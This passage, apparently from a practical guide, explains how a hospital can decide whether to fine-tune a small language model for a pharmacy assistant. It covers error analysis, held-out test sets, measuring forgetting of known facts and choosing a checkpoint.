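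Small models have more to gain from fine-tuning on narrow tasks. In the test of medical calculators, Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points higher with fine-tuning than with a worked example. A hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers, for privacy or cost, therefore has more reason to fine-tune than one that can use a leading commercial model.

Even when training works, the model cannot identify the document a fact came from. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists this and the cost of updates as the main limitations of storing knowledge in weights.

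### Deciding whether to fine-tune

The hospital should first work out how many errors fine-tuning could fix. In the earlier example, the right passage was in the prompt for only 45 of the assistant's 125 errors, so training it to read passages better could fix at most those 45. Training may help if most of them involve an ignored table heading or a wrong patient group, but it won't if they come from outdated documents.

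The hospital can next try cheaper remedies: adding worked examples to the prompt, using a newer model, or putting the most relevant sentence at the top of the prompt. Soudani and colleagues found that this last method outperformed every combination of fine-tuning and ordinary retrieval they tested.

If enough errors remain to justify fine-tuning, the training examples should look like the assistant's real work, with a question, the passages a search returned and an answer that cites one of them. Examples without passages need screening. One way is to ask the model each question ten times, then either remove the examples it never answers correctly or change their answers to "I don't know". The training set should include examples the model can already answer for every kind of question.

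The hospital should keep four sets of questions out of training:

- **Pharmacy questions about other drugs.** Splitting the data by question would leave the same dose limits in training and test, as in the study of 2024 events. Whole drugs should be on one side or the other.
- **Facts the model already had.** These can be 400 general pharmacology questions that it answered correctly in every one of ten attempts, asked without documents.
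- **Questions whose passages lack the answer.** Training on answers alone could make the model abstain less often.
- **Passages with a changed figure.** If the tuned model's answer ignores the change, it has learned the number instead of how to read the table.

Even the untuned model will get some of the 400 known facts wrong on a second test, because the hospital selected questions that the model had always answered correctly. The hospital should therefore retest the untuned model as well and compare the two. If the untuned model misses 4 and the tuned one misses 12, training has probably made the model lose about 2% of these facts. That is a small loss for an assistant that takes its limits from documents, but a hospital would want to know which drugs the eight extra errors involve.

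The hospital should run these tests after every pass through the training data and decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy it will accept. Suppose accuracy on new pharmacy questions is 91% after one pass, 92% after two and 92.5% after five, while accuracy on known facts goes from 98% to 97% to 91%. The hospital should keep the version after two passes, since three more add half a point on pharmacy questions but lose six on known facts. If training helps with format or reading, most of the benefit should appear early. If the score is still climbing slowly after many passes, the model may be memorising the examples.

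The chosen version then has to outperform the untuned model in the complete system, with the same search, documents and tools, on questions that nobody used to choose between versions. The hospital will have to repeat the comparison whenever the developer releases a better general model, because switching to the new model may help more than tuning the old one.
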